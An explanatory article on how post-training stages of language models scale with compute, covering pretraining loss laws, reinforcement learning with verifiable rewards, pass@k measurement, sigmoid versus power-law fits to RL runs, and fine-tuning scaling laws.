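# Scaling laws after pretraining: how post-training and reasoning models improve with compute

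## What is a scaling law, and what comes after pretraining?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources spent on it. The best-known scaling laws describe pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Over a wide range of budgets, multiplying the computing power used for pretraining (called "compute") by a given factor lowers the prediction error by a predictable factor. Companies use this regularity to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use it to estimate how capable future models will be.

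Much of the progress since late 2024 came from stages to which nobody had fitted the classic scaling laws. After pretraining, developers now train their models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. The resulting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The amount of compute used for RL has grown fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and the increase from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold. The paper describes knowledge of how to scale RL as lagging behind this growth and still "more art than science". If RL and the other later stages scale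 less predictably than pretraining, forecasters can infer much less about a future model from the amount of compute planned for it.

### The pretraining law

Pretraining laws predict the loss. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, averaged over text kept out of training. Lower is better. A loss of 1.8, in the natural-logarithm units (nats) that most papers use, means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in six. In its usual form the law reads

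L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

where C is the compute, a is a constant that depends on the text and the units, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. E is a floor. Even a perfect predictor could not know for certain which word a writer will choose next, so some loss remains however much compute goes in. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call E the irreducible loss and the other term the reducible loss.

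Only the reducible loss follows a power law, meaning that multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies this loss by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the reducible loss, and a hundred times the compute leaves 79%. Halving it would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, which is why the law was useful.

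The figure of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study done mostly at OpenAI. The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, and the compute trend held over a 100-million-fold range. They saw no sign of the curve levelling off, though they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

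Pretraining takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations for a model of N parameters and D tokens, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

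Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote the loss as a function of both choices:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here α and β are separate exponents for size and data. If a developer always picks the best split of the budget, both fractions shrink with compute at the same rate, and the formula reduces to the one-variable law above with a compute exponent of αβ/(α+β). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published plot and found that the original paper's constants were off because of rounding and a fitting procedure that stopped too early. Their fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data. It implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the published constants implied about 70.

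These corrected exponents combine to a compute exponent of about 0.18. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports 0.16 from the same data, using a different fitting method. At those values, ten times the compute leaves 66% to 69% of the reducible loss, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' fit leaves 89% of the whole loss. Much of the gap arises because Kaplan and colleagues included no separate term for irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues find that omitting this term can understate an exponent more than twofold.

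Leaving the floor out of a scaling law changes short-range predictions only slightly, but it can make long-range ones far too low. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 and the true floor, the lowest loss that even a perfect predictor could reach, is 1.8. A formula with that floor and an exponent of 0.17 predicts a loss of 2.27 at ten times the compute, while one with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 predicts 2.23. A few noisy training runs could hardly distinguish the two formulas. At a million times the compute, the first predicts 1.87 and the second predicts 1.25, which is below the floor and so impossible.

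Even the advice on splitting the budget depends on details. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's group to how the earlier runs had lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) over training. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of the disagreement in tiny two-layer networks by changing only whether they counted the parameters that turn tokens into vectors. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the equation, training setup and optimisation method can each change the fitted law.

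Still, the laws have predicted real runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss, made shortly after the run began, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks. That fit covered only problems that every smaller model had solved at least once in many tries, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Loss can also understate gains in ability. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned image models to classify pictures and found that classification kept improving with model size after the models' original loss had begun to flatten towards its floor.

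### The stages of a current model

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to lower its next-token loss on raw text, with every token providing a training signal. The pretrained model contains most of the knowledge the final model will have, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model receives prompts paired with example answers, written by people or other models, and learns to imitate those answers. Training still minimises next-token loss, but only on the answer tokens. Because the measured quantity is the same, the pretraining formula is more likely to apply unchanged to SFT than to any other later stage.

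In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score how much people would like a given answer. The original model then writes its own answers to prompts and is trained to raise their scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The score is a prediction of human approval and can be wrong.

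OpenAI found that RLHF, which followed pretraining, contributed little to GPT-4's exam results. On multiple-choice questions, the model did equally well on average before and after RLHF. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes post-training (all the training after pretraining) in those years as a step that was cheaper than pretraining and adjusted style and behaviour. Forecasts of a model's performance could therefore leave out post-training with little loss of accuracy.

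That changed with RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with tests, and training raises the share of attempts that pass the check. In one step of the standard setup used by Khatri and colleagues, the model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, 768 in all, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A checker scores each attempt, and the procedure compares that score with the average for the same problem. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The update then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Wolfe describes this comparison within a group, known as group relative policy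 optimisation (GRPO), as the most common approach in published work on reasoning models.

There are two reasons to doubt that this loop would follow the pretraining law. First, the feedback is sparse. An attempt of ten thousand tokens receives a single score, which the basic method applies to every token alike, whereas pretraining on that many tokens would provide ten thousand separate corrections. Second, the feedback depends on the model's current ability. When all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The set of useful problems therefore changes as the model improves, whereas a page of pretraining text yields a loss at any level of ability. RL also requires the model to generate its training material as it goes, so RL compute includes generating the answers as well as updating the model.

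A trained model uses compute each time it answers a question, and this is called test-time compute or inference compute. The model's parameters no longer change, so the compute goes into producing the answer rather than into optimisation. A reasoning model, meaning one trained mainly by RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, may produce thousands of tokens per question. Each token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, so writing 10,000 tokens takes roughly fifty times as much compute as writing 200. OpenAI's first charts for o1 showed scores rising with both test-time compute and RL compute.

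Developers vary the order and repeat stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for one, went straight from pretraining to RLVR with no example answers in between.

### Counting solved problems

RLVR has no natural counterpart to the loss on a page of text, so researchers mostly count solved problems. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Simply making k attempts and looking gives a noisy answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex, uses a steadier method. Make a larger number n of attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k from those n would contain at least one success:

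pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

The second term is the share of selections that contain only failures, and the benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 attempts are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25 and the formula gives a pass@10 of about 0.95. The simpler calculation, 1 − 0.75^10, gives 0.94, and the Codex paper shows that it underestimates pass@k on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the method assumes each attempt is an independent draw from the model.

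Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10. Suppose one model always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem a quarter of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but the first has a pass@10 of 25% and the second has a pass@10 of 94%. Training the second model to succeed every time would raise its pass@1 from 25% to 100%, but its pass@10 only from 94% to 100%. A scaling curve for one measure therefore may not resemble the curve for the other.

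### Three claims inside "the same pattern"

People who say that post-training scales like pretraining may mean that performance improves predictably with compute, that it improves steeply, or that it keeps improving as compute grows. An RL run could improve steeply, and so regularly that its first half predicts its second, but then stop improving permanently with 40% of the problems unsolved. That run would fit the first two meanings but not the third.

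One claim is that performance follows a simple, predictable curve. Researchers can test this as OpenAI tested its GPT-4 forecast, by fitting a formula with a few constants to small training runs, recording the prediction, and then doing the large run. The formula can be a power law, but for later stages researchers have also used sigmoid curves, which are S-shaped and level off, and log-linear curves, in which the score rises by the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. The claim fails if long runs become unstable or if the fitted constants keep changing as data points are added.

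Whether pretraining and RL improve by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in compute is a separate question. In pretraining, a tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss by about a third, according to fits that include a floor. For RL, the comparable measure could be the share of remaining failures that a tenfold increase eliminates, but loss is measured in nats and failures are counted in problems, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. A tenfold increase also takes a different amount of compute in each case. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's ratio of RL to pretraining compute, ten times the RL compute would still have been under 40% of the pretraining compute, so RL could have given more improvement per unit of added compute, even with a weaker return per tenfold increase.

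The most demanding claim is that the curve continues over many orders of magnitude without a ceiling, and forecasts several years ahead depend on it. Kaplan and colleagues' data, which span eight orders of magnitude, set the standard, although pretraining does not meet it perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their own trend at high compute and had only two comparable runs at full scale. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so for RL the question is whether scores level off earlier, at a ceiling that more compute does not raise. Such a ceiling would differ from the floor in the pretraining law, which no model could get below because it comes from the unpredictability of text. If a model stalls at 60% on problems that all have known answers, the limit lies in the model or its training, and a different recipe (the full set of choices in a training method) might raise it.

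## How is scaling measured after pretraining, and which curve fits?

A pretraining curve plots next-token loss against the number of arithmetic operations used. RL has no standard choice for either axis. Because it gives the model no text to match, researchers have measured rewards, pass rates, benchmark scores and error rates instead, and have plotted them against operations, hours, training steps or problems. Some of these choices change the curve's shape and not just its scale, so the same run can look like steady progress in one plot and a stall in another.

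### The vertical axis

Researchers met this difficulty earlier, when they trained RL agents to play video games. The usual measure is mean episode return, the average number of points per game, and it does not rise smoothly with compute. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) replaces it with "intrinsic performance", the smallest amount of training compute that would produce an equally good agent, and finds power laws on that scale. But because intrinsic performance is measured in units of compute, ten times the compute can by definition produce ten times the intrinsic performance, and we can't predict from this how well the agent will play. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a variant of the Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by their results. Ratings rose log-linearly with compute, and the fitted line allowed predictions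 up to two orders of magnitude ahead. It seems that much of the unevenness in episode return came from how the games award points.

For language models, the reward is the measure most directly tied to training, but its scale is arbitrary. Khatri and colleagues give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a rise in the pass rate from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes a rise in mean reward from −0.20 to 0.20, which is twice as large. Rewards also differ in what they count. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward for coding problems to the fraction of ten tests that a program passes, so a program that fails one test earns 0.9, though it would score 0 on a benchmark that requires passing all ten.

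All-or-nothing scoring makes curves steeper. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains small models on chess puzzles and gives a reward of 1 only if every move of the solution is right. A model that finds each move 80% of the time would solve 33% of five-move puzzles. At 90% per move it would solve 59%, so a 10-point gain in accuracy per move becomes a 26-point gain in puzzles solved.

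The choice of problems to score also matters. Rewards on the training problems may partly reflect memorisation, since a long run returns to the same problems many times. Khatri and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 problems from the training source and have the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 steps, so each point on their curve averages 16,000 answers. Using the pass rate on held-out problems is closest to pretraining practice, but it measures improvement on problems like those in training, and users care about other tasks. A benchmark such as AIME, an American mathematics competition, comes closer to those tasks, but the sets researchers use have only 30 problems a year, so a single problem gained or lost moves the score by more than three points. The two measures can also diverge. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches (few answers per update), benchmark scores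 stalled while the held-out pass rate kept rising.

Measured scaling also depends on problem difficulty and the number of attempts. On the easiest chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues' larger models soon approached a perfect score, and their fitted slopes shrank for that reason alone, so the main analysis uses only puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Pass@1 rose throughout RL, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell a little, so someone who saw only the pass@16 curves might conclude that RL hardly scales.

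Some researchers plot the error rate, the share of problems missed, and call it a "loss". On a logarithmic axis, a fall from 40% to 20% covers the same distance as a fall from 4% to 2%, although the first is a gain of twenty percentage points and the second a gain of two. Fitting a straight line to such a plot assumes a power law in which errors shrink towards zero, which fixes the accuracy ceiling at 1 from the outset. Because an error rate is not a next-token loss, its exponent is not comparable with those of the pretraining fits.

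### The horizontal axis

Shen and colleagues measure compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, because they compare pretraining with RL and the two stages use hardware with different efficiency. Khatri and colleagues use GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run, which is closer to what a developer pays for. In their standard setup, 64 processors generate answers and 16 update the model. When one group waits for the other, the wait adds GPU-hours but few FLOPs. Their curve became markedly steeper when they used a method that immediately sends each new version of the model to the processors generating answers. They attribute this to less idle time. Any gain from reducing idle time would not show up if the curve were plotted against FLOPs.

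Training steps are the easiest unit to record, but each step tends to take more compute as RL proceeds, because answers get longer. Cheng and colleagues fitted the same runs against GPU-hours and against steps. For a model trained on mathematics and tested on AIME 2025, the exponent that sets the steepness of the sigmoid was 1.71 with GPU-hours and 3.05 with steps. Their straight-line fits imply that GPU-hours grew roughly as the 1.4th power of steps, so switching to steps should multiply the exponent by 1.4, to about 2.4. The remaining difference suggests that the data constrain the exponent only loosely. The ceiling should not depend on the units. It barely changed for this model (0.262 and 0.259), but for a model trained on mathematics and code, the fitted ceiling on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench dropped from 0.485 to 0.380 when steps replaced GPU-hours.

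Measuring training by the number of problems is also difficult because problems repeat. Khatri and colleagues' model trains on 48 problems per step, so it gets through its training set of about 52,000 problems in roughly 1,000 steps and sees only repeats after that. A plot against distinct problems would therefore end in a vertical line, since the pass rate keeps rising after the count stops. Counting repeats avoids this, but if the batch size is constant, the count is simply proportional to the number of steps.

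### One run or many

Researchers fit pretraining scaling laws to many finished runs, each with its own model size, amount of training text and final loss. This is why the laws can help them choose a larger model.

Most RL curves follow a single training run. The model, training problems and recipe stay fixed, and each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during the run. Such a curve can help predict only how that run will continue, not how results would change with a larger model or a different set of problems. *How to scale RL*, in the newsletter Interconnects, describes the method as predicting the last part of a training curve from early measurements, for a given starting model, and says it is very different from pretraining scaling laws.

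Using checkpoints is more defensible here than in pretraining. Pretraining runs usually lower the learning rate as they go, so a checkpoint from the middle is worse than a model whose run was planned to end there. Khatri and colleagues hold the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so their checkpoint at 8,000 GPU-hours is much the same model that a shorter run would have produced. But the checkpoints are not independent, because chance variation early in a run affects every later one. This makes 75 points from one run much weaker evidence than 75 runs.

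Shen and colleagues applied the design of pretraining scaling studies to RL. They ran RL on 36 pretrained chess models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, fitted a line to each run, and related the height and slope of each line to the model's pretraining. Using small models and a board game kept the compute low enough for this many runs. To test the formula, they left out one run at a time, refitted it on the other 35 and predicted the missing curve, with a typical error of about 0.02 in pass rate. This is a harder test than extending a partly observed curve, because the missing run contributed no points to the RL part of the fit.

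### How researchers fit a curve to one run

Khatri and colleagues discard data from about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, when the pass rate climbs fast and almost in a straight line. Because fitting the curve's ceiling, midpoint and steepness all at once proved difficult, they try 71 ceilings, from 0.45 to 0.80, with each of 100 midpoints, find the best steepness for every pair, and keep the combination with the smallest squared error. In a 16,000-GPU-hour run, they fit the curve to the points up to 8,000 GPU-hours and compare its extrapolation with the results from the second half.

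To measure how much results vary by chance, they trained the same recipe three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, so they treat a difference of less than 0.02 between two recipes' ceilings as noise. Steepness is harder to compare because a slightly higher ceiling can offset a slightly gentler curve in the fit, so they first refit both recipes with a shared ceiling.

Fitting a curve to the first half of a run and predicting the second half is a fairly easy test here, because most of the gain comes in the first half. The values reported for the main recipe (a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.92) imply that the run had made about 90% of its eventual gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. The largest run, fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours and continued to 100,000, had made about 93% and 98% of its gain at those points. These tests confirmed that a curve that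 was already flattening kept flattening as the formula predicted. That result has value, since less stable recipes fail even this test, but predicting the ceiling from the steep part of the curve would be harder.

*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) follows a similar procedure, with compute measured in FLOPs. After automatically removing outliers, it fits a curve to the earlier points of each run, 71% of them on average, and tests it on the rest. Removing outliers keeps an anomalous evaluation from distorting the fit, but in RL a sudden drop can also be the start of a collapse. For runs too unstable to fit with a sigmoid, the study uses as the ceiling the best score reached before the budget ran out or performance collapsed. Comparing these ceilings with those of the other runs needs some caution, because the best of several noisy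 scores tends to overstate performance, and because it is observed while the other ceilings are extrapolated.

### Three formulas and how they relate

The sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fit is

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after compute C, R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. The formula is easier to grasp after some rearrangement:

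(R − R0) / (A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still to come, and this ratio grows as a power of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the ratio by 10 if B = 1 and by 100 if B = 2. The same pattern appears in chess. If a player's Elo rating rises linearly with log compute, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as a power of compute, and the win rate follows a sigmoid from 0 to 1.

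The power law appears at high compute. When C is far above Cmid, the term (Cmid/C)^B is small, and for any small x the fraction 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x. Substituting gives

R(C) ≈ A − D/C^B, with D = (A − R0)·Cmid^B

This has the same form as the pretraining law, except that performance rises toward a ceiling instead of loss falling toward a floor. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the remaining gap to the ceiling by 10^B.

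The straight line appears in the middle. Let q be the share of the total gain that the run has made so far. The slope of the sigmoid against the base-10 logarithm of compute is

2.303 · B · (A − R0) · q · (1 − q)

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. The product q(1 − q) peaks at one quarter, when q is one half, and changes slowly around that point. Near Cmid the curve is therefore almost straight, rising by about 0.58·B·(A − R0) per tenfold increase in compute. The exponent B does not determine the slope alone, as Cheng and colleagues point out. A run with a large B but little left to gain can be flatter than a run with a small B and far to go.

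If a run starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.70, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the line through the midpoint rises by 0.23 for each tenfold increase in compute. The power law at high compute is 0.70 − 4,000/C, with C in GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −3.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
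| 20,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, the sigmoid and the line never differ by more than 0.003. That is far less than the variation between Khatri and colleagues' repeated runs, so no realistic experiment confined to that range could tell the two curves apart. At a million GPU-hours, the sigmoid has levelled off at a 70% pass rate, while the line is close to 100%. The line passes 100% at about 1.5 million GPU-hours, so no pass rate can follow it indefinitely.

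The S shape depends on plotting compute on a logarithmic axis. With B = 1 and a linear axis, the same curve rises fastest at the start and flattens steadily from there.

### Sigmoid, power law or straight line

Khatri and colleagues chose the sigmoid mainly because its estimates stayed stable when they changed the fitting range. On their largest run, a power law fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours implied a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the run levelled off near 0.65. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74. The sigmoid's ceiling was 0.645 in both fits. They also note that sigmoids suit scores with upper and lower bounds, and that a power law falls towards minus infinity at low compute, so researchers must discard early points, of which an RL run has few.

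The power law's failure is roughly what one would expect from the algebra. The run's fitted midpoint was about 10,900 GPU-hours, and both of those fits included points well below it, where a power law no longer approximates the sigmoid. Fitting the slow early rise requires a low exponent, which makes the gap to the ceiling close slowly, so the fitted ceiling must lie far above the data. When Khatri and colleagues used only points from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave the right ceiling. The comparison is strong evidence against using a power law for early forecasts of such a run. It is no evidence against performance following a power law near the ceiling, which the sigmoid itself implies. The search capped the sigmoid's ceiling at 0.80, which ruled out an overestimate as large as the power law's. The cap probably did not decide the result, though, because the fitted ceiling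 of 0.645 is well inside the permitted range.

A similar problem occurs in pretraining. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits two curves to the same pretraining losses. A single power law levels off at a loss of 1.04, while a sum of two power laws, one for the steep early fall and one for the slower decline, levels off at 0.11. In both pretraining and post-training, the limiting value is the least certain part of a fitted curve because it lies beyond the data.

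The choice between sigmoid and straight line is less settled. Shen and colleagues use the line because most of their runs ended before the curve began to flatten, so they couldn't determine the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to two RL runs of the same 14-billion-parameter model, each scored on five benchmarks. Both formulas explained between 84% and 99% of the variation in the scores, and the line fitted better in three of the ten cases, even though it has only two adjustable parameters and the sigmoid has three. They then continued training from step 200 to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line. The run on mathematics and code flattened, and the sigmoid matched it better on the mathematics benchmarks, the planning benchmark and the average score. In both runs, predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for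 coding and planning.

### A theory of the curves

Cheng and colleagues also propose an explanation for why such simple formulas fit. In their mathematical model, the language model answers a problem by picking a strategy from a fixed list, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic shortcut, and then carrying it out. Only some strategies are valid for a given problem. In the phase of training that the theory describes, RL moves probability from invalid strategies to valid ones and no longer improves their execution.

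Let p be the probability of picking a valid strategy for the training problem. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model is very small, p grows at a rate proportional to

[p(1 − p)]²

One factor of p(1 − p) reflects the learning signal, which is strongest when successes and failures are evenly mixed. The other comes from how a language model converts its internal scores into probabilities, since a change in the scores hardly moves a probability close to 0 or 1. As a result, p grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. It grows about eight times as fast at 0.5 as at 0.1 or 0.9, and more than 600 times as fast as at 0.01. Benchmark scores follow the same pattern to the extent that the benchmark problems resemble the training problem in the model's internal representation.

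Cheng and colleagues prove that a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute both approximate the exact solution of this equation over a limited range, with an error that shrinks roughly as the square of the change in p. In most of the cases they plot, the upper bound on this error is smaller for the sigmoid, but in one case where p goes from 0.65 to 0.95, the bound is 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the line.

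The assumptions are strong. A single training problem stands in for tens of thousands. Execution has stopped improving, and every valid strategy succeeds equally often. Each valid strategy starts out as likely as any other valid one, and each invalid strategy as likely as any other invalid one. The model's features (its internal descriptions of problems) do not change. The features that govern execution on the benchmark are orthogonal to, or do not overlap with, those in training, so learning to execute one problem has no effect on another. The features that govern the choice of strategy do overlap, and always in the helpful direction. Elapsed training time stands for compute, even though each step of the real runs took more GPU-hours as answers grew longer. In practice, transfer does not always help. After RL on mathematics, the same 14-billion-parameter model fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on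 a test of tool use.

Under those assumptions, the theory explains why two formulas with opposite long-run forecasts can describe the same stretch of training almost equally well, as the fits had already suggested. It does not justify treating the fitted A as a limit on the model. In the derivation, A need not equal the score at which training would settle, and in the real run on mathematics, the best-fitting sigmoid for the benchmark MATH500 had a ceiling of exactly 1.0, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed.

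## Do fine-tuning on examples and learning from preferences follow power laws?

Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, minimises next-token loss, and power laws describe its progress fairly well when measured by that loss. RLHF instead trains the language model to raise a reward model's score. As training continues, the language model's true quality typically rises, peaks and then falls, so it doesn't follow a power law.

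### Fine-tuning laws

An early study at OpenAI expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. Then they worked out how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to match the loss of a fine-tuned one. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

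D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of characters in the fine-tuning set and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. For a model of 40 million parameters and a fine-tuning set of 300,000 characters, the formula gives about 140 million characters, nearly 500 times the size of the set. The measured ratio was closer to a thousand, which is a modest miss for a fit that covers four orders of magnitude in model size and three in data.

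Both exponents are small, so ten times the fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by only 1.5, and ten times the parameters multiplies it by 2.4. A tenfold larger model therefore raises D_T about as much as a hundredfold larger fine-tuning set. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, k rose elevenfold, α fell to 0.096 and β stayed the same. Pretraining on material closer to the target increased transfer, but enlarging the Python fine-tuning set then raised D_T by a smaller factor.

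The formula holds only while fine-tuning data is scarce, which the study defines as at most a tenth of what a model needs to come within 1% of its best achievable loss. When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models ended up worse than models trained from scratch, an effect the researchers call ossification. They tested only one target, and they trained on raw code, whereas modern SFT uses prompts paired with answers.

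Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, came closer to that setting. They fine-tuned Google models of 1 billion to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation, with up to 25 million examples, and measured perplexity, which is derived from next-token loss. Their formula is

L(X, D) = A / (X^α · D^β) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is a floor, and X is either the model's size or the amount of pretraining data. Because the two powers multiply, a larger model removes the same fraction of the reducible part whatever the number of examples. A version that added the terms, as the Chinchilla formula does, predicted held-out results slightly less well on average.

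| Task | Exponent for model size | Exponent for pretraining data | Exponent for fine-tuning data | Exponent for fine-tuning data with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.081 |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.025 |
| Summaries in four languages | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 0.030 |

The first three columns of exponents are for full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. LoRA, which uses fewer resources, freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. With full fine-tuning, using ten times as many examples leaves 71% of the reducible part on English–German and 82% on summaries. With LoRA, it leaves between 83% and 94%. In every row, increasing model size by a given factor helps more than increasing the pretraining text or the number of examples by the same factor.

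The fits predicted most held-out points closely, but they did badly when Zhang and colleagues extended them from 8 billion to 16 billion parameters on English–Chinese translation, especially for LoRA and for prompt tuning, another method that trains few parameters. The researchers attribute this to having only four model sizes and to unstable pretraining of the largest model. The data also evidently did not determine the floor, E, precisely. For the same summarisation task, E was 0.98 with full fine-tuning, 0.2 with LoRA and 0.0005 with prompt tuning, but the three values should agree if E measures only how unpredictable the summaries are.

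In most settings, lower perplexity correlated strongly with higher automatic quality scores. The exception was full fine-tuning on English–German across model sizes, where the correlation between perplexity and quality scores was only −0.18. This setting also has the steepest exponent in the table.

Other formulas may do equally well. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and fitted

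L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

where p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and G is a "transfer gap" that no amount of pretraining removes. With a large G, more pretraining soon stops helping, whereas Zhang and colleagues' formula has no such limit. Barnett considers it highly plausible that some other equation would predict the data better. The evidence for a power law in fine-tuning data is therefore good over the ranges tested, but there is no settled law that combines it with the other resources.

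### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

Developers now use SFT largely to teach reasoning, by training a model on long worked solutions ("traces") written by a stronger model. Researchers usually measure the results of this training by counting solved problems, and a power law is much harder to find in those counts.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, held the number of training updates fixed and varied how many different traces the model saw. With 51,200 updates, the open model Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after one pass through 51,200 traces. It averaged 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 traces. Even 400 traces repeated 128 times beat the single pass by 12 to 26 points, depending on the benchmark. The researchers used the learning rate that worked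 best for the single pass, so the comparison was not designed to favour repetition.

Much of the gain from repeated passes came from the models learning to stop and give an answer. Unfinished attempts score zero, and after one pass the models finished their reasoning in only 24% of attempts, hitting the length limit in the rest. After 32 passes they finished 89% of the time. Training on traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 passes, models trained on wrong traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, and those trained on correct traces scored 37.3%. The researchers suggest that wrong traces may come from harder problems, but the result also fits the idea that the model is learning how to lay out an argument and already has most of the mathematics from pretraining.

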